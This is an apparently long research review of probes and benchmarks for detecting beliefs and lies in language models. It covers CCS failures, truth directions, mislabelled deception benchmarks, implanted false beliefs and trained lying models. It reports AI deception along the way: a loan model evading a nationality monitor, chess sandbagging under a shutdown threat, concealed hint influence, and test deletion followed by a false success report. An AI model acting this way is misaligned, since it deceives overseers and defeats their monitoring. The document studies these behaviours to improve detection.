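|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? | Yes | Heads | 1 | 0 | (1 − 1)² = 0 | 0² = 0 |
| Is 22 + 59 = 237? | No | Heads | 1 | 0 | (1 − 1)² = 0 | 0² = 0 |
| Is Lyon in France? | Yes | Tails | 0 | 1 | (0 − 0)² = 0 | 0² = 0 |
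| Are whales fish? | No | Tails | 0 | 1 | (0 − 0)² = 0 | 0² = 0 |

This probe has a loss of zero and gets only half the questions right. All 16 possible outcomes of the coin flips give the same loss. One outcome matches the correct answers and another reverses them exactly, but the loss is no lower for those two than for the other 14.

The proof shows that such probes are possible, but not that training will find them. A real probe's readings never reach 0 or 1, so its loss can only approach zero, and a linear probe may be unable to express a given rule. With four questions and thousands of numbers in each activation, a linear probe could fit almost any set of coin tosses, much as a probe can memorise the random labels in a control task, but with thousands of questions it has to rely on features that the activations contain in a form it can use. Truth might be the most prominent of these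 features, but CCS would then succeed because truth happened to be prominent in that model and dataset, and logical consistency would not explain its success.

### Bananas, sheds and Alice

Farquhar and colleagues tested which features CCS finds by giving film reviews to Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, and using CCS to classify each review as positive or negative. It did well with ordinary prompts. When they added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt, accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, which is chance. They trained 50 probes that differed only in their random starting weights, and a substantial number of these separated "Banana" from "Shed" with 100% accuracy.

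Principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which the data vary most and ignores logical consistency, also detected the random words. CCS and PCA generally agreed with each other more than their accuracies alone would predict, which suggests that the consistency requirement in CCS contributed little. A probe trained with labels worked well throughout, so the activations still contained the right information about the reviews.

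In the next experiment, the prompt described a character called Alice as an expert on film reviews, gave her a randomly chosen opinion of each review, and ended with "I think it is" followed by "positive" or "negative". CCS and the other methods that don't use labels now predicted Alice's opinion instead of the tone of the review. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the probes may only have detected whether the last word matched the word used for Alice's opinion. CCS could also be defended on the grounds that the prompt says everyone agrees with Alice and copies her answers, so her opinion is arguably the right way to complete the sentence. This defence doesn't work for "Banana" and "Shed", which have nothing to do with the question.

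A third experiment made Alice's opinion harder to spot. In the examples, she correctly answered questions about the topic of a text, except that she always gave the wrong answer for companies because she disliked capitalism. The final question did not state her answer. The CCS probes did well on other texts, but on texts about companies, almost half of them gave the wrong answer Alice would have given. PCA stayed accurate, so the result counts against CCS more than against methods that don't use labels in general.

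Levinstein and Herrmann had less success with CCS, even though they added nothing to the prompts. They used plain sentences and their negations as the pairs. The probes reached a low loss, but their accuracy was between 50% and 57% because they had learned to detect the word "not". At the fourth-last layer, the average reading was 0.990 for affirmative sentences and 0.012 for negated ones, although only about half the sentences in each group were true.

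Normalisation was supposed to prevent this by giving the two groups the same average activation, so that a linear probe can't give them different average scores before it converts those scores to probabilities. But these readings came from a non-linear probe, which can use other differences between the groups. The linear probes did no better, with accuracies of 53% to 56% according to *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs*, a shorter version of the paper. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) notes more generally that normalisation removes the most prominent unwanted difference between the two versions, but the next most prominent difference need not be knowledge.

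### Why negation reversed the readings

Language models learn by predicting text, so one suspicion was that truth probes detect how probable a statement is. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) tested this with simple statements such as "The city of [city] is in [country]". In LLaMA-2-70B, the correlation between a statement's truth and the probability the model assigned to it was 0.85 for these statements and −0.63 for their negations. After "The city of Paris is not in", the model gives France the highest probability, although completing the statement with France makes it false. A probe that detected probability, or how closely two words are associated, would therefore work on affirmative statements but tend to mislabel negated ones.

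Marks and Tegmark tested how well a probe could do using probability alone by training some probes on text with no factual claims, half of it ending in the most likely word and half in an unlikely one. These probes did well on statements where truth and probability go together, but worse than chance on some where they don't. Probes trained on true and false statements generalised much better, especially when the training data included opposites. In the 13- and 70-billion-parameter models, probes trained on "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y" were over 95% accurate on whether a Spanish word had a given English meaning. Number comparisons and translations seem to have nothing in common except that each is true or false.

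Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explain the earlier failures with two directions. The general truth direction, t_G, points from false to true for all the statements they studied. The polarity-sensitive direction, t_P, points from false to true for affirmative statements but from true to false for negated ones. They approximate the activation for a statement as

a ≈ μ + τ·t_G + τ·p·t_P

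where μ is the average activation for the topic, τ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one.

The difference between the average true and false activations is then 2(t_G + t_P) for affirmative statements and 2(t_G − t_P) for negated ones. Suppose a probe measures how far activations lie along t_G + t_P, because its training data were all affirmative. On negated statements, the gap between its scores for true and false is proportional to

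(t_G + t_P)·(t_G − t_P) = |t_G|² − |t_P|²

If t_G has length 3 and t_P has length 2, the difference between their squared lengths is 9 − 4 = 5, so true negations still score higher than false ones. If both have length 2, the difference is zero and the probe does no better than chance. If t_G has length 2 and t_P has length 3, the difference is −5, and false negations score higher than true ones.

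The balance between the two directions can change from layer to layer. In LLaMA-2-13B, Marks and Tegmark found that the direction separating true from false statements about cities was opposite to the one for their negations in early layers, unrelated to it in later layers, and finally the same. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports a similar change. Probes trained on simple affirmative statements had an almost perfect AUROC on statements of the same kind from layer 4 onwards. On negated statements, they almost always scored false statements above true ones from layer 4 to layer 10 (an AUROC close to 0). In the middle layers, the same kind of probe worked on both kinds of statement. A researcher who chose a layer by accuracy on affirmative statements could therefore easily pick one where the probe ranked negated statements in reverse.

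When Bürger and colleagues trained on both affirmative and negated statements, t_G separated true from false with an AUROC of 0.98. They found the same two-direction pattern in models from the Gemma, LLaMA and Mistral families, and t_G also worked on statements joined by "and" or "or" and on German translations. So at least these models had a direction that handled negation correctly, which the probes trained on affirmative statements had missed. They claim only that the structure has at least two dimensions, because other kinds of statement might reveal more.

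### Making a model treat false statements as true

A probe can also be accurate without reading anything that the model uses. Levinstein and Herrmann compare such a probe to someone who forecasts share prices by reversing the advice of an uncle who is always wrong. The forecasts are good, but they aren't the uncle's beliefs, and he buys shares based on his own mistaken forecasts. Marks and Tegmark used causal interventions to test whether the model uses a truth direction.

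They gave the model two Spanish translations, each labelled TRUE or FALSE, then a third for it to label. While it processed the third, they pushed its activations along a truth direction, just far enough that the average false statement would look to the probe like the average true one. Let D be the probability of "TRUE" minus the probability of "FALSE". For pushes from false to true, the effect is

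(D after the push − D for false statements) / (D for true statements − D for false statements)

If D is normally 0.80 for true statements and −0.60 for false ones, and the push raises the second figure to 0.59, the effect is 1.19/1.40 = 0.85. An effect of 0 means that nothing changed, and 1 means that the model accepted the false statements as confidently as it usually accepts true ones. These are some of the results for LLaMA-2-13B:

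| Training data for the direction | How they found the direction | False to true | True to false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statements about cities and their negations | Difference between averages | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| Statements about cities and their negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Difference between averages | 0.70 | 0.54 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 |

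Logistic regression, the standard way to train a linear probe, looks for the best boundary between the classes. Another method draws a line from the average false activation to the average true one. For the cities data, the two kinds of probe classified the translations with very similar accuracy, even though one direction had about twice the effect of the other.

The direction in the third row came from text with no true or false claims in it. As a probe, it was poor at recognising truth in general, but pushing the model's activations along it still changed many of the model's verdicts. Marks and Tegmark suggest that this may be because true translations also tend to be probable, with a correlation of 0.95, though they list the result among their unanswered questions. A large causal effect therefore doesn't by itself show that a direction represents truth. Marks and Tegmark also say that,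 because they used simple, uncontroversial statements, they can't distinguish truth from being commonly believed or easy to verify.

### How far truth directions generalise

Recent work suggests that what truth probes detect depends on both the model and the type of statement. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that more capable models represent truth more consistently across negation. This calls into question Levinstein and Herrmann's view that the probing methods were to blame for probes' failures, since a weaker model may have no consistent representation for a probe to find. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) tested classifiers like Azaria and Mitchell's on transformed versions of statements and concluded that representations of truthfulness rely on superficial resemblance.

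*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) makes the broadest comparison, covering definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical truths as well as several kinds of dishonesty. Linear probes trained in one domain generalised well to most of the others but failed on sycophantic lying, where a model says something false to please the user, and on what the paper calls expectation-inverted lying. A probe trained on all the domains together performed strongly on all of them. The paper concludes that models contain some truth directions that are general, some that are shared by a few domains and some that are specific to one. Bürger and colleagues had found a hint of this earlier. After they removed both of their directions from the activations, a probe could still separate true from false statements about cities, but it did not generalise to other topics.

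Joint training succeeded, so a general direction exists, but finding it took labelled examples from the difficult domains. A developer who wants to catch a new kind of dishonesty won't have such examples. The paper also found that training a text predictor to be a chat assistant moves sycophantic lying further from other types of truth, so a probe that worked before this training might not work after it.

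Truth probes have become much better since 2023, and their original failure on negation has a convincing explanation and a remedy. In several families of models, a direction in the middle layers tracks the truth of simple statements across topics, negation and some changes of grammar. The evidence is weaker for statements that a model makes under pressure or to please someone. A truth probe may also fail to catch deception. *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) shows that some models can mislead without stating anything false, and research published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that lie detectors based on activations did much worse on models trained to have hidden beliefs.

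### Rejecting a probe and trusting one

Accuracy on held-out examples repeatedly failed to distinguish better probes from worse ones. Azaria and Mitchell's classifier passed a test on unseen topics but failed on statements containing "not". Bürger and colleagues found that on unseen topics, logistic regression scored 94.6% and a classifier based on the general truth direction t_G scored 93.9%. When they tested both on lies and honest replies from a model playing roles such as an estate agent, logistic regression fell to 79% and the other classifier stayed at 93.8%.

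Researchers discovered the errors by asking how beliefs should behave. If a model believes that the earth orbits the sun, it should not also believe that the earth doesn't. Its opinion of a film review should not depend on whether someone has typed "Banana" at the end. What it believes can differ from what Alice believes. Representationalists, dispositionalists and interpretationists can accept all three, at least as rough generalisations. So researchers had good reason to reject these probes as belief detectors without settling the dispute about belief. This supports Cronbach and Meehl's view that an incomplete theory is enough to start testing.

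A probe that is consistent across negation may still not detect beliefs. Beliefs should be consistent in this way, but so should many other things, including an accurate record of what some consistent person believes. Levinstein and Herrmann used negation to test a probe trained by another method, and its failure was a reason to distrust it. Burns and colleagues made consistency across negation part of the training objective for CCS, and a low loss turned out to be very weak evidence that the probe had found beliefs.

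Adding more rules of logic or probability may not solve this. Farquhar and colleagues expect powerful models to represent the beliefs of many people and groups, because this helps to predict what they write. If Alice's beliefs are coherent, a model's representation of them can pass any coherence test that the model's own beliefs would pass. Researchers need a different idea to tell the two apart, for example that a model relies on its own beliefs when it acts for itself and on Alice's when it predicts Alice. That is also only part of a theory, and it is less secure than the negation rule because it assumes that the model has its own point of view, distinct from all the characters it can play.

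Failures can be ambiguous too, as Cronbach and Meehl warned. When a probe gets negations wrong, the probe may be flawed, or the model may have no consistent state to find. In the models that Bürger and colleagues studied, the problem was fairly clearly the probe, because they found a direction that handled both affirmative and negated statements. If nobody can find such a direction in a weaker model, people will disagree about whether it has badly organised beliefs or none at all. The answer depends on how much coherence belief requires, which more experiments on the same model won't settle. The failure on sycophantic lying is similarly ambiguous. The probe may have missed a lie, or the model may, in that conversation, represent the user's claim as true.

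Marks and Tegmark deliberately chose facts that their models were very likely to know, so their results can't distinguish a detector of truth from a detector of belief. The two should give different readings when a model is mistaken. A probe can't detect a fact that the model has no information about, so on a simple mistake its output might match the model's error or be arbitrary. If it matched the error in case after case, that would be much better evidence that the probe detects belief. This test requires statements that researchers have independent reason to think the model gets wrong, and one way to get them is to train a model to accept something false.

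## Labelling lies and implanting beliefs

Besides statements that a model wrongly accepts, researchers need cases where it says something it doesn't believe, to distinguish a detector of belief from a detector of what the model says. Benchmarks for lie detectors try to supply these cases by questioning a model in different situations and comparing its answers. Other teams train a model on false information until the model seems to believe it. With either method, researchers still have to show what the model believes.

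### Asking neutrally and asking under pressure

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, define a lie as a statement that differs from what the speaker believes and that the speaker makes so that someone will accept it as true. Their benchmark has 1,500 examples, each built around a proposition with a known answer. One proposition concerns the US poverty rate in 2020, which was 11.4%. They label each example as follows:

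1. Give the model a pressure prompt, in which the true answer conflicts with some other goal, and record what the model states.
2. Ask it neutrally about the same proposition three times. If the proposition has a yes-or-no answer, ask two more questions that test the belief indirectly.
3. Have another language model extract the answer, if there is one, from each response.
4. If the neutral answers are consistent, treat them as the model's belief. If the statement under pressure contradicts them, count it as a lie.

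If a model answers 11.4% whenever someone asks neutrally but writes 4% in a press release for a politician who wants good news, MASK counts that as a lie. If the press release gives no figure, MASK records an evasion, and if the neutral answers disagree with each other, it records that the model has no belief. A model that consistently answers 9% and also writes 9% in the press release is inaccurate but honest.

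Ren and colleagues tested 30 models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied on 27% of the examples and Grok 2 on 63%. Across 27 models, those trained with more computation tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60).

They labelled 150 examples by hand, and these labels matched the automatic ones 86.4% of the time. They also asked GPT-4o a follow-up question designed to remove the pressure to lie. Its answers about whether it had lied matched the benchmark's labels in 83.6% of the cases where it had not been evasive. The hand-labelling shows how well the second model reads the responses, but it would not catch a mistake in the labelling rule, because people following the same rule would repeat it. The follow-up is much like the earlier neutral questions, so its agreement with them is weaker evidence than agreement between independent methods.

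One of MASK's six categories has no neutral questions. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) explains that in these examples the model's instructions already supply the facts. The labels therefore assume that the model believes what its instructions say.

Liars' Bench, a 2025 benchmark by Kieron Kretschmar, Walter Laurito and colleagues, also defines a lie as a statement that the model believes to be false. Its settings vary in what the belief is about and in the model's reason for lying. In an early version of one setting, called Harm Pressure, a user asks a multiple-choice question about viruses and says that the correct answer will help to build a bioweapon. If the model answers incorrectly, but answers correctly when the user doesn't mention a bioweapon, the benchmark labels the incorrect answer as deceptive.

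### Reflex, role-play and changed belief

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, by Lewis Smith, Bilal Chughtai and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, argues that contradictions like these don't reliably identify the deception that matters most for safety. The paper focuses on strategic deception, in which a system systematically tries to give someone a false belief to achieve something.

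A false impression can also come from a reflex. A dog that whines at the door and then plays in the garden has misled its owner, but it may only have learned that whining gets the door opened. Whining that continues when the owner is clearly sceptical suggests a learned habit more than a plan. Smith and colleagues find the same ambiguity in a model that researchers trained to assess loan applications. The model summarised each application, and another copy read the summary and made the decision. Training rewarded the model for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from the other countries more critically, which the monitor did not penalise.

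The model might have been planning to hide its reasons, or it might have acquired a habit of using harsher words for some nationalities. Smith and colleagues think the habit is more likely because the task was so narrow, but say this needs investigation. They recommend changing the situation in ways that should matter only if the model is planning. For example, if researchers convinced the model that nobody was monitoring the summaries, it would have no reason to carry out a plan to evade the monitor, but a habit would continue.

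Role-play causes a different problem. In one MASK example, the model's role is a secret service agent guarding classified documents under the White House. Only the agent knows that there has been an incident, and the President asks whether the documents are secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured him that they were, and described its own rigid posture and steady voice. MASK would label this reply dishonest, but the model seems to have treated the prompt as a request for fiction, and a novelist who writes a liar's dialogue isn't trying to deceive the reader.

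Smith and colleagues tested whether models find such prompts believable. They showed several Google models instructions from MASK and instructions written by real users of a software tool, and asked whether the models would be likely to see each one in real use. All the models except Gemma 3 27B found most categories of MASK much less plausible than the real instructions. Since a yes-or-no question might itself suggest that something is artificial, they also asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to guess what job the writer of each prompt had. It very often guessed an AI safety researcher or a machine-learning engineer for MASK, but seldom for the real prompts.

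These tests show that a model can recognise the prompts as artificial when asked, but not that it had this in mind while answering the President, although the stage directions suggest that it did. Smith and colleagues think that mistakes in the labels matter less when researchers use MASK for its original purpose of comparing how often models lie. But they found that larger and newer models generally consider the prompts less believable. If those models treat more of the prompts as fiction, MASK may count more of their replies as lies, which could explain part of the negative correlation between computation and honesty.

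Smith and colleagues found a related problem when they tried Harm Pressure on Gemma 3 27B. The model often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it was deliberately disrupting the user's plan. A model trying to mislead the user would have hidden this, unless it was not capable enough to suppress its usual disclaimers. Gemma may instead have been refusing while still following the instruction to reply with a single letter. Kretschmar and colleagues have since made the prompts less heavy-handed. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, also reports unreliable labels in this setting.

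The prompt may also change what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini in its standing instructions that it was Qwen, a model from another developer. Without those instructions Gemini says it is Gemini, so a benchmark that compares the two answers would count "I am Qwen" as a lie. They then told the model, "You can stop roleplaying now," and asked it about itself. After a MASK prompt, it almost always identified itself as Gemini again, but after the Qwen instructions it usually still said it was Qwen. It changed its answer only after long questioning with convincing evidence or jailbreak-like prompts. When the instructions said "Pretend you are Qwen", it identified itself as Gemini again as soon as they told it to stop. The models also rated the Qwen instructions as far more plausible than MASK's. Smith and colleagues conclude that the instructions probably changed Gemini's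 belief about itself.

The comparison with "Pretend you are Qwen" makes simple pretence unlikely, but the model could still be accepting the identity, in Friedman and Duede's sense, without believing it. A call-centre worker may answer in a client's name without forgetting who employs her, and a model may similarly have learned to keep whatever identity a company gives it. To distinguish this from belief, researchers would need tasks where the right answer depends on the model's identity but nobody asks about it.

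One commenter on the paper doubts that role-play is a useful category here. An actor has a character of his own to return to, but a model trained to imitate many kinds of writer may have only a default character that it adopts more often than others. If so, returning to that default when someone says "stop" would not prove that the model had been pretending. On this view, safety depends on whether the model would drop the role without being told to if the stakes became real.

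### How wrong labels reward the wrong detector

All these problems can make labels systematically wrong. Suppose a benchmark labels 500 of its 1,000 replies as lies because they contradict the model's neutral answers, but in 100 of those cases the prompt had changed the model's belief. Those 100 replies were sincere, so 10% of all the labels are wrong. A perfect belief reader would therefore score 90%, while a detector that had learned to flag any contradiction with the neutral answers would score 100%.

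AUROC has the same problem. The perfect belief reader gives a high score to 400 of the 500 replies labelled as lies and a low score to everything else. Given a random "lie" and a random "honest" reply, it ranks the "lie" higher 80% of the time and ties 20% of the time. A tie counts as half, so its AUROC is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.90, while the other detector's is 1.0.

A team normally sees only a detector's score on the benchmark. If it somehow knew that exactly 100 labels were wrong, but not which ones, it could work out these limits:

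| Score on the benchmark | Lowest possible accuracy about belief | Highest possible accuracy about belief |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80% | 100% |
| 95% | 85% | 95% |
| 100% | 90% | 90% |

For example, a detector that scores 95% disagrees with 50 labels. At best, all 50 of those labels are wrong, and the detector is mistaken only about the other 50 mislabelled sincere replies. At worst, all 50 are correct, and it is mistaken about 150 replies. No detector can score above 90% without repeating some of the benchmark's mistakes, so a team that picks the highest-scoring detector will pass over the perfect belief reader.

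Random labelling errors do less harm than errors that follow a pattern a detector could learn. The errors would follow such a pattern if plausible prompts changed the model's beliefs and implausible ones didn't. But if the labels were wrong in a random 10% of cases, a detector that was right about belief in a share *a* of cases would score 0.9*a* + 0.1(1 − *a*) on average. This is highest when *a* is 1, so a perfect belief detector would still score highest, at 90%.

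MASK can also miss lies, because it checks only one proposition per example. In one case Smith and colleagues describe, a visitor asks whether the staff of a church know about any rodents there. The model admits that they do, so MASK doesn't count a lie, but the model also invents the claim that the pests are nowhere near the sanctuary. Smith and colleagues had another language model read whole conversations and judge whether the first model had lied. Its verdicts often differed from MASK's labels, and when Smith and colleagues inspected the disagreements, they frequently agreed with the judge. But if they adopted its verdicts as the ground truth, the judge would score 100% by definition, and nobody could use the benchmark to tell whether a probe was better than the judge.

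### Detectors trained on labelled lies

A large test of these methods had disappointing results. *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026) used about 200,000 examples from eight families of models in 12 settings, some based on MASK. In one setting, the model is told that it will be permanently shut down if its chess rating goes above a limit, and it then chooses a worse move than it does without the threat. In another, a star marks the correct answer to each example question but a wrong answer to the last question. The model picks the starred answer and justifies its choice without mentioning the star.

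They first labelled the examples with simple rules, such as whether the model's answer changed under pressure. GPT-5 then reviewed the labels with full information about each case and changed about 25% of them, mostly in sycophancy and self-sycophancy, where a model favours text presented as its own. A user's hint sometimes changes an answer at random, in either direction, and the simple rule had counted every random change towards the user's opinion as sycophancy.

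The reviewed labels are probably better, but the evidence for them is limited. Hopkins and colleagues compared GPT-5 with one human annotator on five or ten examples per category, and the two agreed on 60% to 100% of them. GPT-5 was also instructed not to infer intent, and to look for conflicts with the evidence in the transcript or with the known answer. A judge following these instructions can remove obvious mistakes, but it has no special way to tell whether a prompt changed the model's beliefs.

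Hopkins and colleagues built the detectors by training Gemma 3 models to answer the question "did you lie?" with a single letter. These detectors answer as text instead of reading activations, but a probe trained on the same labels would inherit the same errors. On the types of lie used in training, their AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95. On other types, it levelled off between 0.70 and 0.75, barely better than asking a model without this training. More varied training data didn't help.

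Qwen3-235B, a much larger model, reached 0.98 to 0.99 with no special training when simply asked. That is encouraging, but another language model produced the labels by reading similar transcripts, so part of the agreement may reflect how such models use the word "lie".

Success on a new type of lie depended on how similar the settings looked. Training on cases where a model denied being able to make ASCII art helped with deliberately bad chess, which also involves a claim of inability. Training on factual lies didn't help with role-play. Hopkins and colleagues offer three explanations for the general failure.

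A model may have no access to the cause of its own answer. When it picks the starred option and then talks about graphs and charts, it may be inventing a plausible reason without knowing that the star made the difference. Training can't teach it to report an influence it can't detect. Models judged transcripts better when asked about another AI than when asked about themselves, which supports this explanation because judging another AI requires no insight into their own workings.

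Some of the labelled lies may also be reflexes. An unsure model could change its answer because of the user's wording, without trying to mislead anyone. A detector trained on such cases would learn to detect agreement rather than lying. The labels for self-sycophancy were especially unstable, with 46% changing under review.

Or the context may have changed the model's beliefs, as Smith and colleagues suggested. A model may hold different beliefs about a product recall while it plays a company's press officer. The detector would then learn to recognise a change of context, which would explain why a detector trained on factual lies did poorly on role-play.

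Each explanation implies that some labels are wrong, because even a model that can't tell why it chose an answer isn't lying when it gives a false reason. But correct labels wouldn't guarantee success either. Smith and colleagues point out that a detector can work on new kinds of deception only if the different kinds share something consistent inside the model, and they expect the simpler kinds to have separate mechanisms. Hopkins and colleagues didn't examine the models' internals, so their results can't distinguish between these possibilities.

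### Training a model to believe something false

Implanting a belief is an attempt to get planted ground truth in a full-sized language model. The leading method is synthetic document finetuning, which trains a model on invented documents that take the false claim for granted. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, used this version:

1. Write several paragraphs describing a world in which the claim is true, with background and consequences.
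2. Have a language model write varied documents set in that world, such as news articles, academic papers and textbooks.
3. Mix 40,000 of these documents with 40,000 ordinary web pages, which helps to stop the model from bringing up the claim in unrelated conversations.
4. Train the model to predict the text of the mixture, as in its original training.

They compared this method with two others. One put the claim in the model's instructions, using the most convincing of 20 prompts. The other edited the weights associated with particular facts. They implanted 24 false claims, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B. The claims ranged from invented recent events to the obviously false claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

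Slocum and colleagues tested whether the model believed the claims by checking whether it used them in other tasks, whether it kept to them when challenged, and whether its activations for them resembled those for ordinary facts. One claim was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. To see whether the model used this claim, they asked it for smart-oven code, safety rules for a commercial bakery, and an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run. The later questions never mention baking temperatures, so the model couldn't succeed by repeating a sentence from its training.

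Models trained on documents and models given the false claims in their instructions generally used the claims in such tasks, but edited models mostly didn't. To challenge the models, Slocum and colleagues told each one that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from first principles, asked it to find the error in a text containing the claim, and had another model argue against it for four turns. Models with the claim in their instructions often abandoned it, while models trained on documents usually kept it and sometimes tried to persuade the opposing model. Longer reasoning made almost no difference in another model, Qwen3-32B.

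The exceptions were mainly claims that conflict with basic knowledge. The model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but it could identify the law as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. We therefore can't simply say that the model believed the law or that it didn't.

*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) reports an attempt to combine the methods by training a model on synthetic documents tied to facts listed in its prompt. This worked better than prompting an ordinary model, but the resulting beliefs were still easier to overturn with repeated push-back than beliefs implanted directly by training on documents.

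### Truth probes on implanted claims

Implanting false claims in a model makes it possible to test whether a truth probe tracks the facts or the model's beliefs. Slocum and colleagues trained probes on ordinary true and false statements, then applied them to the implanted claims. Except for the most obviously false claims, the probes usually classified the implanted version as true and the original fact as false. A probe that detected only truth wouldn't do this, because implanting a false claim about the usual temperature for baking cakes doesn't change the real one. The result is therefore some evidence that these probes detect belief.

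But the probes responded similarly when the false claim was only in the model's instructions. Slocum and colleagues say that the model didn't really believe those claims, because it gave them up under pressure. If they are right, the probes were detecting something weaker than belief, perhaps whatever the model was treating as true in that conversation. Someone who thinks that beliefs are fragmented could reply that the model did believe the claims until it was challenged, and we can't tell from the probe readings which description is right.

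In a stricter test, Slocum and colleagues looked for any direction that would expose the implanted falsehoods. They implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and added 20 topics with nothing implanted. They then trained a probe to separate true from false statements on 59 of the 60 topics and tested it on the remaining one. They included the true implants so that the probe couldn't succeed just by detecting which claims came from synthetic documents. The probe identified most of the implanted falsehoods, but it missed three of the five invented events set before the end of the model's original training data and all of those set after it.

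The model may still have believed the claims that the probe caught. Slocum and colleagues examined one such probe with a sparse autoencoder and found features related to hypothetical situations and to how normal something seems. The synthetic documents also contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text does. The probe may have picked up this difference in style, and a model could believe a claim and still represent it as surprising.

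### Why implanting returns to the original question

Smith and colleagues began their project hoping that implanted beliefs would solve the labelling problem, but lost that hope because nobody can assume that the training worked. They praise the tests by Slocum and colleagues, but point out that researchers would use essentially the same tests on any belief, implanted or not. Implanting a belief provides a trustworthy label only if those tests can establish that Llama believes cakes should be baked at 450°F, and in that case they can also establish what it believes about Lyon.

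Implanting beliefs still gives researchers a controlled comparison. They have the same model before and after training, and they know which claim the training targeted. If the model starts to use that claim in its work and defends it when challenged, a belief detector's reading for the claim should change too. Under most theories of belief, the detector has failed if its reading doesn't change. The comparison is weakest for implausible claims, where the tests of belief disagree with one another.

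Lying makes the problem harder, because a model that hides a belief does not reveal it when asked. Researchers often study deception with model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have some fault. Cooney and colleagues describe a circularity in using these to test lie detectors. To show that a model organism is lying, its makers must prove that it believes the opposite of what it says, which is itself a form of lie detection. They can therefore use only lies that are detectable in some way, and this biases the test towards easy cases.

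Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of model organisms and found only limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. The makers had usually confirmed only that the models behaved as intended. Some of the underlying models also gave unreliable reports about themselves. An ordinary Llama 3.3 70B, for example, falsely confessed to hidden goals and similar faults on 17% to 27% of questions.

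Cooney and colleagues then trained 13 model organisms whose written reasoning reveals beliefs that they deny in their answers. One family works out the user's gender and adapts its advice accordingly, but denies knowing the gender when asked. Training had shaped the written reasoning too, so the researchers needed evidence that it was more than another learned output. They tested the models on new tasks where the hidden belief would matter but no one asked about it, and the gender models behaved as intended 60% to 78% of the time. The researchers hadn't expected 100%, because the tasks encouraged the behaviour without requiring it.

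The detectors that had done well on prompted lies mostly failed on these models. Cooney and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on lies and on honest replies, so that guessing scores 0.50. On models only prompted to lie, the three detectors that don't read the model's written reasoning had median scores between 0.81 and 0.85. On the trained models, one activation probe fell to 0.52 and another to 0.65, while a method based on the model's answers to unrelated questions fell to 0.50. A judge that read the written reasoning scored 0.82, but it had an advantage because the researchers had used the same reasoning to verify the beliefs.

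The probe that scored 0.65 had worked well on a model that was only prompted to keep the user's gender secret, so the training seems to have caused its failure. Training may have changed how the model represents a lie, or it may have turned the denial into a reflex that the model no longer treats as false. The new tasks show that the model still uses what it knows about gender, but they can't show how it represents the denial.

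### What each side accepts

A researcher who has worked on several lie-detection studies published a reply to Smith and colleagues. The researcher agreed that these problems had slowed progress but argued that progress remains possible, and recommends targeting statements that a model believes are false, whether or not it intends to deceive anyone. The researcher argues that for many factual statements, though not all, whether the model believes them has a clear and measurable answer, and cites the tests by Slocum and colleagues as an example of how to find out. Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) use this definition of lying across a varied set of models in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*.

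Smith and colleagues consider this proposal promising. A model that strategically deceives by assertion must say something it believes is false, so a detector of such statements should catch the deception, along with many harmless falsehoods. But they think the labelling problems return in a new form. A model trained to give a wrong answer after a certain phrase may know that the answer is wrong, or may have learned that the phrase changes which answer is right. It is also unclear whether a line spoken in a story should count as a known falsehood.

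The disagreement is partly about which cases to expect. Someone testing a detector on whether a model thinks Lyon is in France can reasonably hope for a clear label. Smith and colleagues are thinking of an advanced system with its own aims, whose relevant beliefs may be about its situation or its developers' intentions. They adopt a version of the intentional stance. They add that several sets of beliefs and goals may predict the same behaviour equally well, and that there may be no further fact about which is correct.

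They also accept labels based on written reasoning for current models, which generally can't carry out a complicated deception without writing it out. If a model writes that it intends to mislead the user, few people would dispute the label. But when every labelled lie comes with a written plan to deceive, a detector can succeed by recognising those plans, and its score is weak evidence that it would catch deception a model keeps out of its written reasoning. Future models may be able to do more without writing it down.

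Smith and colleagues are more hopeful about studying models that act as well as talk, such as coding agents that find ways to cheat on their tests. When an agent deletes a failing test and then reports that all the tests passed, its action is evidence of what it knew, though researchers would still have to rule out a habit acquired in training. Another approach is to train detectors on simple lies and hope that they also work on strategic ones. Smith and colleagues argue that nobody can yet test whether this has succeeded, but they don't claim that it will fail.

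In February 2026, about 25 researchers discussed these choices at a workshop held by the research organisation FAR.AI. According to *What We Learned at the FAR.AI Deception Workshop* (2026), they agreed almost unanimously that a paper on detecting deception should explain how it establishes ground truth. Their favourite test was a contest in which one team trains a model to carry out a secret deceptive task and another team, which may question the model, tries to catch it. They gave low ratings to transcripts of models that had simply followed an instruction to lie.

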